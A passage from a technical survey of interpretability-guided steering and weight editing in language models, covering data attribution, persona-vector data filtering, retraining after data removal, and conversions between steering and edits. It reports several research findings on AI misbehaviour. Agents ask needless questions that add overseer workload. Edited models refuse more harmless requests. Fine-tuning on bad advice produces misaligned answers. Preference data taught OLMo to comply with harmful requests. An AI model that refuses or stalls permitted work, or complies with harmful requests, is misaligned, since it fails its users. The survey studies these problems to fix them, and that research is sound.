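| Lowest combined membership score | 0.959 | 0.933 |
| Highest score on Min-K%++, a single method | 0.974 | 0.489 |

In Tülu, selection beat the random draws by about 0.01, but the draws themselves ranged from 0.949 to 0.981. In Llama, selection was clearly harmful, and even the examples with the lowest scores worked better than those with the highest. The scores also seem to reflect style more than membership in the training set. When Bodin and colleagues compared training examples with unused ones from the same source, written by the same model, the scores distinguished them barely better than chance.

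Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, use actual influence scores. They keep every example of a concept but give more weight to the influential ones, with separate weights at each layer. To define the concept, they write prompts with two endings, such as "striding giraffe" and "soaring cloud", and φ measures how strongly the model prefers the first. They then use the weights in two existing steering methods, AcT and LinEAS, which shift and rescale activations so that their distribution on one set of texts resembles their distribution on another.

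With LinEAS, influence weighting cut the share of toxic continuations from 9.5% to 1.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 10.1% to 5.2% in Llama-3.2-3B, without changing MMLU scores. Influence weighting also reduced toxicity with AcT, but Llama's MMLU score fell from 51.7% to 27.6%, close to random guessing. When AcT was used to make Llama write about everyday things such as balloons, it succeeded 2.9% of the time with influence weighting, compared with 25.1% with equal weights.

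These comparisons use equal weighting as the baseline. A stricter test would shuffle the same weights among the examples, because any uneven weighting makes the result depend on fewer examples and may change the strength of the intervention.

### Truthfulness and the choice of token

Zhang and colleagues use truthfulness to illustrate how the three kinds of attribution could work together. They start from representation engineering, a 2023 steering method that uses randomly chosen contrasting examples from question-answering datasets, finds the layer by trial and error, and steers at the last token. They suggest using data attribution to choose the examples, component attribution to choose the layer, and input attribution to choose the token.

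Zhang and colleagues point to two later papers as partial support. One used causal tracing to choose the layer and token. The other found that affirmative and negated statements give different truthfulness directions, so a vector built only from sentences like "Paris is in France" may fail on sentences like "Paris is not in Spain". Zhang and colleagues call noticing this difference a manual form of data attribution, which stretches the term, since it doesn't score any individual example. They also grant that the original choices may have been fine, and that the last token might even be the best one.

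*GrAInS* (2025) uses input attribution to choose the steering direction instead of the position. It scores each input token with integrated gradients, removes the tokens with the largest effect, and measures how the last token's activations at a given layer change. The main direction of variation (the top principal component) across many such changes becomes the steering vector for that layer. This method doesn't require an opposite version of each prompt, but deleting words can make a sentence ungrammatical, and the vector may partly reflect that change in grammar.

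### Persona vectors as a data filter

A steering vector can also be used to score training data. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extracted directions for character traits such as "evil" and sycophancy, starting from a description of the trait in plain language. They then compared each training answer with the answer the model would already give:

score = v · [a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer)]

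Here v is the trait direction and a is the activation. If the training answer measures 3 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 1, the score is 2, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait. If both measure 3, the score is 0, and the model has little of the trait left to learn from the example. Adding the same vector during fine-tuning means the weights don't need to move in that direction to fit the data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this use as preventative.

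*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) connects this score to influence functions. It takes φ to be the activation along v, replaces H with the identity matrix, and drops the terms that link the weights to the activations. This leaves the product of v with the gradient of the loss at that layer. The paper then replaces this gradient with the difference between the two activations. This last step isn't rigorous, since the gradient needn't point along that difference.

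The shortcut scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds, or 57 seconds when it left out the model's own answer. An influence function took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The shortcut's scores worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but were less reliable when it didn't. On maths solutions with deliberate mistakes, the fastest version sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

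Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on only the 5% of a real conversation dataset that the fastest score rated safest. The model followed instructions as well as one trained on the full dataset, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100, compared with 2.3 for the other model. Training on less data would probably have lowered that score anyway, so the most important comparison is with a model trained on a random 5%.

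### Deleting data and training again

Removing training examples and repeating a fine-tuning stage is retraining rather than editing, because it produces a new model from an earlier checkpoint and may change any weight. It's also a good test of a data attribution score, which is meant to predict the effect of removing those examples.

In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a fault in OLMo 2 7B to its preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the original request, but it complied 95% of the time when the request ended with something like "(no more than 50 words)".

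They collected 150 prompts that showed the fault and averaged the difference in activations between the new answers and the old ones to get a vector. Adding this vector to the earlier model reproduced the fault, including its dependence on the extra instruction. They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected answers matched the vector. In many of the top pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

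Retraining without the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than any other method in the comparison, including a gradient-based score, a language model judge, and random deletion. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered maths performance. Both changes made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Removing all data from four of the 20 models that had written the answers reduced harmful answers by 84%, but this was the best result from several ways of choosing the four.

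Olmo 3's preference data had a similar effect. Before training begins, Goodfire's *predictive data debugging* uses the preference pairs to forecast which behaviours training will strengthen. Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo, reports that this method traced part of a rise in harmful compliance to individual pairs. It also revealed a behaviour nobody would have thought to test for, as training made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

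### Comparisons with random deletion

Random deletion is a necessary control because training on less data can weaken a behaviour by itself. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful comparisons, retraining the model 12 times for each condition. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful. Deleting a random 20% of the examples barely changed this share. Deleting the most influential 20% lowered it to about 40%, and deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

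A classifier that rates harmfulness was worse than influence scores at finding the examples that mattered, presumably because all the training examples were harmful. When half of the data was good advice, the classifier did about as well. Filtering OLMo's data with influence scores from Qwen or Llama generally had a smaller effect than filtering it with OLMo's own scores.

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) first tested several methods on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples.

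| Method | Share of bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| Influence function (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Linear probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

With 800 answers per model, the influence function's advantage over random removal is small enough to be noise. The judge, which only read the examples, did best.

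They then tried the same methods on seven ordinary habits that OLMo 3 shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the top-scoring 10% or 25% of 25,000 examples was generally no better than removing the same number at random, with refusal the only clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data didn't make the model use them any less.

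Targeted deletion has therefore beaten random deletion mainly for refusal and for bad data that researchers added themselves. Goodfire's repair fits this pattern, since its target was a failure to refuse. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) also studied refusal, and gained up to 4.5 percentage points in accuracy by retraining without flagged examples. It compared this only with training on all the data, so the gain could have come from having fewer examples rather than from which ones were removed. For steering vectors, the closest equivalent to a comparison with random deletion is the ten random draws in *Genesis Steering*, which give little reason to select examples by membership score.

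Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits came from an earlier training stage, and that fine-tuning only brought them out as part of a general assistant persona. Training on coding problems alone produced every habit except refusal, though some were weaker. Removing every bold marker from the fine-tuning data didn't make the model use less bold text. When they started from a checkpoint before that earlier stage, filtering worked somewhat better, but still less well than they expected. Their fine-tuning used only 1% of the original data and a LoRA update, so a full run might give different results. But if they are right, removing such a habit could require filtering and repeating the earlier stage, which used 100 billion tokens.

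## Converting steering into weight edits, and edits into steering

Steering needs extra code to change the activations every time the model runs, while an edited model needs no extra code. Someone with a working steering vector may therefore want to move its effect into the weights. Some kinds of steering can be converted exactly with a line or two of algebra, and others only approximately. Turning an edit into a steering method involves more guesswork.

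### Three conversions

Take a matrix W with a bias b, which turns an input h into Wh + b and adds the result to the residual stream. Steering that output with a constant vector gives

Wh + b + αv = Wh + (b + αv)

Adding αv at every token is therefore the same as permanently changing the bias, for any value of α. Many current models have no bias here, but an editor can add one. A bias acts on every token of every text, so it can't reproduce steering applied only to certain tokens or prompts.

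A rank-one weight update W + uaᵀ, such as a ROME edit or the rank-one LoRA shown earlier, also adds a fixed direction, u, but scales it by a · h, which depends on the input.

Removing a direction converts too. If v has length one, subtracting the output's component along v gives

Wh − v(v · Wh) = (I − vvᵀ)Wh

so an editor can replace W with (I − vvᵀ)W. This is another rank-one update, with u = v and a = −Wᵀv. To keep the direction out of the whole residual stream, the editor has to make the same change to every matrix that writes to the stream, including the token embeddings, and to any biases. One could fold the subtraction from the sign-error study into the weights in this way, but the study applied it at one token, and the folded version would act at all of them.

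For example, let W have rows (1, 0) and (1, 2), let v be (0, 1), and suppose the steering adds 3v. The rank-one update with u = v and a = (3, 0) matches the steering on the first input.

| Input h | Output Wh | With steering | With the rank-one update | With v removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 5) | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 6) | (2, 0) |

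The update has no effect on the second input and pushes the third twice as hard as the steering does. Changing a to (3, 3) would make the update match the steering on all three inputs, because the two entries of each input add up to 1. But an input of (1, 1) would then get a dose of 6 instead of 3. A change to W can imitate a constant vector only to the extent that some weighted sum of the entries has the same nonzero value for every input.

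### Fitting one change to many inputs

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, worked out the best imitation of this kind for an instruction in a prompt, such as a request to translate a word. At a given token, let a be the attention output without the instruction and δ the difference that the instruction makes. The first matrix of the MLP, W, then has to produce W(a + δ) while receiving only a. A rank-one update does this exactly:

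(W + Wδaᵀ/‖a‖²)a = Wa + Wδ

Adding δ to the block's final bias takes care of the part that bypasses the MLP. Both changes are right for one token only. Over many tokens, the constant vector with the smallest squared error is the average of the δs, which gives some justification for the usual difference of means. The best weight change is

(Σ Wδᵢaᵢᵀ)(Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula without the term that protects old facts.

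Mazzawi and colleagues applied both kinds of change, layer by layer, to Gemma 3 1B and then left the instruction out of the prompt. After a fit to ten examples, the model added and multiplied lists of numbers perfectly. It translated French words with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% when the instruction was in the prompt, and named the capitals of countries with 47.6% accuracy, compared with 79.0%. When they stored invented dictionaries with 32 entries, accuracy was 91% instead of 100%, and it dropped much further when the question had a different format from the examples used in the fit. As with the input (1, 1), a new format produces activations that the fit never covered.

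### Where the equivalence ends

The bias identity is exact because both changes happen in the same place. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared changes in different places, asking when steering can do what fine-tuning does to an MLP block. In most current models, the block multiplies two signals together:

MLP(h) = D(φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh)

Here G, U and D are weight matrices, φ is a non-linear function, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. With m for the neuron activations φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh, small changes to the three matrices change the output by about

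(ΔD)m + D[φ′(Gh) ⊙ Uh ⊙ (ΔG)h + φ(Gh) ⊙ (ΔU)h]

Steering the block's input by Δh produces the bracketed part, with GΔh in place of (ΔG)h and UΔh in place of (ΔU)h. The match is loose because one shift replaces two separate weight changes. It also has no counterpart to (ΔD)m. ROME and MEMIT edit D, so steering before the block is a poor substitute for that kind of edit. Steering after the block can supply the missing term.

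Adila and colleagues steer the whole residual stream after each layer. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output accounted for only 40–70% of the size of the layer's total output, so steering the MLP alone would miss much of what fine-tuning changes.

Steering the total has its own limitation. Suppose a layer outputs x + F(x), where F sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer maps −1 to −1 and 1 to 2, but we want it to give −0.5 and 2. Editing the weights that follow F changes the output to x + cF(x), which is still −1 when x = −1 because F(−1) = 0. Steering that scales the total by 0.5 corrects the first output but changes the second to 1. Combining the two, with c = 3, gives 0.5(x + 3F(x)), which is right for both inputs.

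Adila and colleagues steered with a small trained module whose adjustment depends on the activation. Across four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, it came within 0.2–0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. LoRA, which trained about ten times as many parameters as the module, did worse than it on the two smallest models and better on Qwen3-4B. When the researchers instead trained a single constant vector for each layer, the version that can be converted to a bias, the gap to full fine-tuning grew to 1.7–4.7 points.

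Adila and colleagues also trained LoRA and steering together. The two at first learned much the same directions, so the researchers forced them to be orthogonal. The combined method was best or tied for best in five of nine model-benchmark combinations, but it never beat the strongest alternative by more than 0.6 points. In theory, LoRA and steering can express different things, but these tasks hardly seem to need both.

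### The same dose curve

A weight edit can have a dose as well, because an editor can multiply ΔW by any number before adding it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, used this to compare vectors, LoRA and direct weight changes in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each question they wrote two matching answers, one showing the target concept and one showing its opposite. If the model gives these the probabilities p and q, then

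preference = log(p/q)

utility = log((p + q)/(1 − p − q))

If p is 0.03 and q is 0.01, preference is 1.1 and utility is −3.2. A strong intervention might reduce p to 0.009 and q to 0.0001. Preference then rises to 4.5, while utility falls to −4.7 because more of the probability goes to other text. Some of that text may be good, so utility is a rough measure of usefulness.

The curves looked similar for all three forms. Preference rose linearly at small doses, then levelled off. Utility was highest near a dose of zero and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that large doses push activations out of the region that later layers handle well. Their formula fits most of the curves with an R² above 0.95, but it has eight or nine free parameters and the curves are smooth, so the good fit is only weak evidence for their explanation.

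Training direct weight changes, LoRA and a steering vector with the same objective gives a more useful comparison. On ten AxBench concepts, where the combined score runs from 0 to 2, Gemma scored 1.62 with direct weight changes, 1.64 with LoRA and 1.65 with the trained vector, but 1.06 with a difference-of-means vector. Qwen scored 1.43, 1.64 and 1.65 with the three trained forms, and 1.00 with the difference-of-means vector. For concepts like these, the method used to find the change seems to matter more than whether the change is applied to the weights or the activations.

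### A steering vector as a score for components

*Steer2Edit* uses a steering vector to decide which components to edit. The procedure starts with a difference-of-means vector v for each attention block and each MLP block, scaled here to length one. The components are the output matrix of every attention head and the outgoing weights of every neuron. For a component with weights W and average input μ, the score is

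g = cos(v, Wμ)

A score near 1 means the component usually writes in the direction of the behaviour, and a negative score means it writes against that direction. The score resembles direct logit attribution with v in place of the logits, and it also leaves out effects through later layers.

The score sets the size and sign of the edit:

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − t, 0)/c

where t is a threshold and c a scaling constant. With t = 0.2 and c = 0.3, scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 give edits of 1, −0.33 and 0. The edit itself is a rank-one update along v:

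ΔW = λ v(Wᵀv)ᵀ/‖Wᵀv‖

This multiplies the component's contribution along v by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖ and leaves the rest of its output unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, ‖Wᵀv‖ is about 2.24, so λ = 1 raises the contribution by 45%, and λ = −2.24 removes it, which is the same as the (I − vvᵀ)W edit. If the component pushes against the behaviour on some input, a positive λ strengthens that push too.

The main tests compared *Steer2Edit* with three activation steering methods: representation engineering, contrastive activation addition and ODESteer, which adapts the steering with a learned function. *Steer2Edit* reports that, at equal performance on ordinary tasks, its method beat the best of them by 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks (harmful requests rewritten to get past safety training), 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. Each figure is an average over two models. The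 table gives the jailbreak results for Llama-2-7B-Chat and includes two other methods that select individual components. One of them, AUSteer, rescales the activations of chosen units.

| Method | Jailbreaks refused | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| Inference-time intervention, balanced setting | 70.5% | 27.2% |
| Inference-time intervention, most refusals | 81.8% | 9.0% |
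| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, most refusals | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| *Steer2Edit* | 88.2% | 28.0% |

After the edit, the model refused 66.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, up from 60.1%, so the edit didn't just make it refuse everything. With activation steering that reached 80.1% on jailbreaks, the model refused 76.0% of these harmless requests.

The side effects are larger in some other tests. In Llama-2-70B-Chat, jailbreak refusals rose from 66.6% to 97.0%, but accuracy on school maths fell from 48.3% to 26.9%. Shorter reasoning also came with lower accuracy on GPQA, a hard science benchmark. The edited Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 5,299 tokens per question and got 44.4% right. With a variant of the edit that shortened its reasoning less, it used 8,780 tokens and got 67.5% right.

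Some of the edits' advantage over steering may come from weak baselines. Two of the steering baselines acted at a single layer, fixed at a third of the model's depth, whereas Panickssery and colleagues had tested every layer before choosing one. The edits' thresholds and scaling constants were also tuned by search.

Spreading small edits over all components destroyed Llama-2-7B's abilities, and so did leaving out the normalisation in g, so the edit has to be sparse and well scaled. None of the tests applied the same edits to randomly chosen components, a comparison that attribution often failed in unlearning. The most interesting evidence for the scores is that the useful edits differed by behaviour. For safety and truthfulness, editing a few attention heads gave most of the benefit, while shortening the reasoning required changes to MLP neurons in many layers.

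### From attributing edits to designing a steering method

Cao and colleagues went from edits to steering. They scored each attention or MLP block by how much its output c raises the log probability of an answer y when added to the residual stream x:

C(y) = log p(y | x + c) − log p(y | x)

They calculated this at the last token, before and after each edit, for both the old and new answers, and took the difference. They repeated this for about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per editing method. In the successful edits, attention in the middle and later layers promoted the new answer, while attention and MLP blocks together suppressed the old one. The finding that attention promoted the new answer led to MEGA.

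MEGA steers the residual stream just after attention in those layers. It records activations on two sets of prompts, one for the original behaviour and one for the new fact, and compresses them to 512 dimensions. It then fits a linear map plus a constant that moves the first set of activations onto the second. A detector applies the map only when a prompt is close enough to the edited fact. Because of this detector, the intervention has no simple equivalent weight edit.

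The map and the detector come from SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the last layer. In the table, the CounterFact score is the average of five measures, and Popular is a set of edits to facts about well-known entities, with questions about the edits' consequences.

| Method | CounterFact, GPT2-XL | CounterFact, LLaMA2-7B | Popular, GPT2-XL | Popular, LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
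| New fact in the prompt | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| ROME | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| MEMIT | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| SAKE | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| MEGA | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

MEGA's large lead over ROME on CounterFact comes mostly from two measures in which the prompt states that the new fact is wrong. In GPT2-XL, MEGA's edits always survived these prompts, while ROME's rarely did. On the other three measures (the edited prompt, paraphrases and unrelated facts), MEGA leads ROME by an average of only about 0.04 in GPT2-XL and 0.02 in LLaMA2-7B.

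SAKE is the better comparison for judging the attribution, because it differs from MEGA mainly in where it acts. MEGA's gain over SAKE is between 0 and 0.04. The layer tests in GPT2-XL also suggest that attribution gave fairly coarse guidance. Steering layers 0–16 failed, as the attribution scores would predict. But MEGA's average was between 0.95 and 0.96 for each of the ranges 15–40, 20–36, 22–47 and 31–47, so the choice among these later ranges made almost no difference. Cao and colleagues compared the ranges on the same 120 edits they used for the final results.

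The choice of component has clearer support. On CounterFact in GPT2-XL, steering MLP outputs produced the new fact at most about 4% of the time. ROME, which edits an MLP matrix in the same model, succeeds every time, but it acts at the subject's name, while MEGA acts at the end of the prompt. On Popular, steering the residual stream after the whole layer did better than MEGA (0.56 against 0.50). The attention version remained the main method because it fitted the attribution results more directly.

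### One agent failure in five model families

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) studied agents' habit of asking needless questions, which they located, steered and edited in several models. The agent sees a workspace with three items and a request such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and must either act on an item or ask a question. Each request appears with the same wording in two workspaces, one containing a single match and one that makes the request ambiguous.

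The environment is small and artificial. The overseer that decided when the agent needed correcting was a fixed rule with access to the right answer, although two human annotators agreed closely with it. The models are also small, at 2 to 14 billion parameters. Zavattari and colleagues could use only five of the thirteen families they considered, because a model had to ask needless questions on some clear requests and act directly on others. Four of the five asked questions on roughly 84–90% of clear requests, and Phi-4 did so on roughly 36%.

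For each layer, they trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would ask. It was almost perfect in the middle and later layers, but so, nearly, was a predictor for Qwen that saw only the contents of the prompt. They therefore relied on steering. With d for the probe's direction, scaled to length one, they set the activation's component along d to a target value r:

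h ← h + (r − d · h)d

This amounts to removing d and then adding the constant vector rd. Suppose the component along d averages 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts. The mild dose sets r to 1, and the strong dose lowers it by another 3, to −2. The layer and dose were chosen on training examples, then tested once on new ones.

| Model | Layer steered, as share of depth | Needless questions turned into actions, strong dose | Mild dose |
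|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 97% of 74 | 20% |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 83% of 76 | 12% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 72% of 79 | 20% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 95% of 81 | 16% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 100% of 24 | 75% |

Steering along random directions at the same layers changed none of the cases. This control is weaker than it sounds, because Zavattari and colleagues ran it only at the mild strength, which barely moves an activation along a random direction. The models' full replies are more convincing evidence. Qwen acted on the correct item in 95% of the steered cases, and gemma did so in all 65 cases that flipped.

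### A readable belief with no effect

A model might ask because it interprets the request as ambiguous. Zavattari and colleagues tested this by training a second probe to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four model families, the probe classified clear requests as clear even when the model went on to ask. In Qwen, its average score was −2.22 when the model asked and −2.65 when it acted, where negative scores mean "clear".

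They then steered Qwen and gemma along this belief direction. Steering towards "clear" removed at most 1 of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Steering towards "ambiguous" in cases where the model had acted produced no questions in Qwen's 13 cases and one question in gemma's 12. The belief and decision directions were nearly perpendicular in every family tested.

So the information was readable, but changing it along the probe's direction did almost nothing. The second half of the test has so few cases that it can't rule out an effect on up to 23% of cases in Qwen and 35% in gemma. The model may also use its belief in a way that a linear probe doesn't capture. Still, training these models to recognise ambiguity better wouldn't necessarily stop the questions. Phi-4 may be an exception. Its average belief score was −12 when it asked and −41 when it acted, so its questions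 seemed to go with real uncertainty.

### Steering behind a gate

The two probes also served as a gate at run time, so the steering acted only if the belief probe classified the request as clear and the decision probe predicted that the model would ask a question. In three runs of 200 new scenarios on Qwen, total failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Instructing the model not to ask unnecessary questions made matters worse, and the overseer stepped in more often in all three runs.

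The gate made the model act without asking on more of the ambiguous requests. Out of roughly 100 such requests per run, the number rose from 8 to 11 in the first run, 6 to 8 in the second and 5 to 9 in the third. Acting without asking is probably a worse mistake than asking a needless question.

In gemma, steering worked better along a "style" direction, which Zavattari and colleagues had computed as the difference in activations between instructions to always ask and instructions to never ask. With the same gate, steering along this direction cut the overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the probe's direction. The two directions overlap considerably in gemma (cosine similarity of about 0.5) but very little in Qwen. The gate therefore seems to provide most of the precision, while the best direction varies from model to model.

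They used a sparse autoencoder to look for a cleaner direction in Gemma. Ten SAE features predicted the decision about as well as the probe did. Steering with them changed 7 of 78 needless questions into actions, while steering with the probe direction at the same mild strength changed 9 of 76. Steering with features that were active for the decision but not for the style, including some that seemed to represent choice and unclear information, changed none.

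### LoRA in the located layers, or in all of them

Zavattari and colleagues trained two LoRA updates for each model to put the correction into the weights. One changed only the layers around the steering site, and the other changed every layer. Both used the same settings and the same training data, which consisted of the overseer's corrections for the failures and the model's own replies for everything else.

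The overseer's workload is (W + 2I)/N, where N is the number of episodes, W the number watched and I the number of interventions. To pass, an update had to halve both the interventions and the workload, lose no more than 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lower the score on a test of general ability by no more than 5 points. The table shows the number of passes over repeated runs of the whole procedure.

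| Model | Confined LoRA | LoRA in all layers | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | All layers: lost 11–14 legitimate questions |
| gemma-2-2b | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | Confined: never asked at all |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Confined: lost 12–15 legitimate questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Confined: lost 51–92; all layers: lost 15 in one run |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Confined: workload fell too little in two runs |

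The confined update won reliably only in Qwen, where it also passed in two further training runs, once exactly at the limit for lost questions. It also left the overseer with less work than gated steering did on the same scenarios (0.225 against 0.385). But it trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million, so its success might come from its smaller size as much as its location. Training the same number of layers elsewhere in Qwen would help separate these two effects.

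Steering worked at the located site in all five families, so a bad location alone can't explain the confined LoRA's failures. One difference is that the gate controlled when steering was applied, while a LoRA has to learn the condition. In gemma, an update confined to three layers couldn't learn the corrections. With 8–12 layers, it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of the 26 layers to learn to ask when the request was ambiguous.

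As a side effect of the update to all layers, Qwen began to repeat questions that the user had already answered, in 9–15 of 100 episodes. Zavattari and colleagues had earlier seen the same fault in three unedited models, in 45–67% of episodes. In the two models they checked, adding the agent's previous question to its prompt eliminated the fault without changing weights or activations.

Phi-4's improvement depends heavily on the measure used. In its first run, the overseer watched 61 of 200 episodes and intervened in 10. Counting each intervention twice, the workload was (61 + 20)/200 = 0.405. After the confined update, the overseer intervened in 5 episodes but still watched 48, a workload of 0.29. Interventions fell by half and total failures fell from 28 to 10, but the workload fell by only 28%.

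Zavattari and colleagues hoped to predict which update would work before training it. After the experiments on Qwen and gemma, they proposed that the confined version would succeed if the decision direction was nearly perpendicular to the style direction. The two directions overlapped least in OLMo-3 (0.07), but the confined version failed there in every run. They then added a second rule, that a steering site near the middle of the network would make the confined version lose legitimate questions. Both rules correctly predicted its failure in Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the first rule predicted a full pass and the second predicted too many lost questions. Both were wrong in the first run, where the update lost only 9 questions but missed the workload target.

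They had decided in advance to stop if the rules failed, so they didn't try a third. Two later runs on Phi-4 make the question look even harder, because no rule based on a fixed property of the model could have been right about both. One run passed every criterion, as the first rule had predicted, and the other lost 11 legitimate questions, just over the limit in the second rule's prediction.

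## The shared assumptions, and what a successful intervention proves

Researchers who use attribution to guide edits or steering usually rely on some of the same six assumptions, often without testing them. The table restates each assumption as a claim that an experiment could contradict.

| Assumption | What an experiment should find | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour depends on few components | Ablating a few high-scoring components removes most of it, and ablating as many others doesn't | Editors and steerers who change only a few components |
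| The place that carries the information is the place to change | Changes work better at sites with higher scores | Both |
| Effects add up | Changing several components has the sum of their separate effects | Editors who change many components, steerers who act at many sites |
| A small change predicts a large one | The effect keeps its sign and grows in proportion to the dose | Steerers, and editors who use gradient scores |
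| The direction means what its label says | Moving along it changes the labelled property and little else | Steerers, and editors who remove a direction from the weights |
| Scores carry over | Sites chosen on one dataset or model beat random sites on another | Anyone who reuses scores |

### How the assumptions hold up

The number of components a behaviour depends on can differ a lot between similar tasks. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares two state-tracking tasks built on different mathematical groups. In one, removing a single attention connection at layer 22 eliminated 94% of the measured effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and a fixed set of four connections accounted for 68.7%. In both tasks, the state took up only one or two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions, so a compact representation doesn't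 guarantee that only a few components update it.

The idea that interventions should target the place that carries the information has the least support. Hase and colleagues found almost no correlation between a fact's trace and the success of an edit. In unlearning, Lee and colleagues found no reliable benefit from knowing the true location, although the oracle in LACUNA did well when the retained data had its own weights. For steering, even a good location may not be enough. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) studies a network whose activations contain information that its behaviour doesn't reflect. Copying activations into middle-layer sites restored the behaviour, with a success rate of 0.889 at the best site, but none of the linear directions tested restored it.

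Additivity is often a usable approximation, as it was for COAR, but in Asiaee's two-component chain the sum of the individual effects was double the true effect. An editor can check additivity by making the whole planned change once and comparing its effect with the sum of the individual effects.

Responses to small doses seem to predict damage better than success. Jing and colleagues used the response to a dose of 0.1 to forecast the effects at 0.25 and 0.5. A single response predicted damage to related facts with an AUROC of 0.84 and damage to general abilities with 0.85, but an effect on the target with only 0.71. Most of the directions that worked without damage did so at just one of the doses tested, so success at one dose is weak evidence of success at the next higher dose.

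A direction's label can mislead if it rests on one kind of example. The sign direction looked like it corrected errors until Agarwal and colleagues tried it on correct solutions, where it also removed minus signs. This may not matter to someone who only wants fewer minus signs, but it does to anyone who wants to use the direction to detect errors.

Scores also transfer unevenly. Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemma's layer 58 pushed towards minus in faulty determinant solutions, even when the model wrote plus, but supported whichever sign the model wrote in faulty integration solutions. The size of an effect can also differ between models, even when the method works on both. Using the same 500 questions and method of building directions, Jing and colleagues moved the target for 13.2% of questions in Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 9.0% for random directions. In Qwen3.5-2B, the figures were 32.0%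 and 8.6%. Zavattari and colleagues found no low-compute measurement that could predict where a confined edit would beat ordinary training.

### The circular argument

Much interpretability research follows a procedure that Wang and Veitch set out as a template. Researchers use a heuristic, such as a probe, to find a candidate location. They record the model's activations there, edit them, and generate new outputs. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count this as evidence that the behaviour is located there.

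The argument becomes circular when researchers try the edit only at the site they chose using attribution. They then treat the edit's success as a reason to trust the attribution, without ruling out that the edit would have worked at most other sites.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the attribution is right if edits at wrong locations often succeed too. Suppose we give the attribution a 50% chance of being right, and an edit at the right location works 95% of the time. If edits at wrong locations work 10% of the time, a success raises the chance that the attribution is right to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If edits at wrong locations work 90% of the time, a success raises that chance only to 51%. ROME is closer to the second case, since it worked almost equally well at nearly every layer tested.

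A failed edit is ambiguous too. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, editing at a site tests both whether the localization is correct and whether the network responds to an edit there. So Phi-4's resistance to steering doesn't show that they had found the wrong layers.

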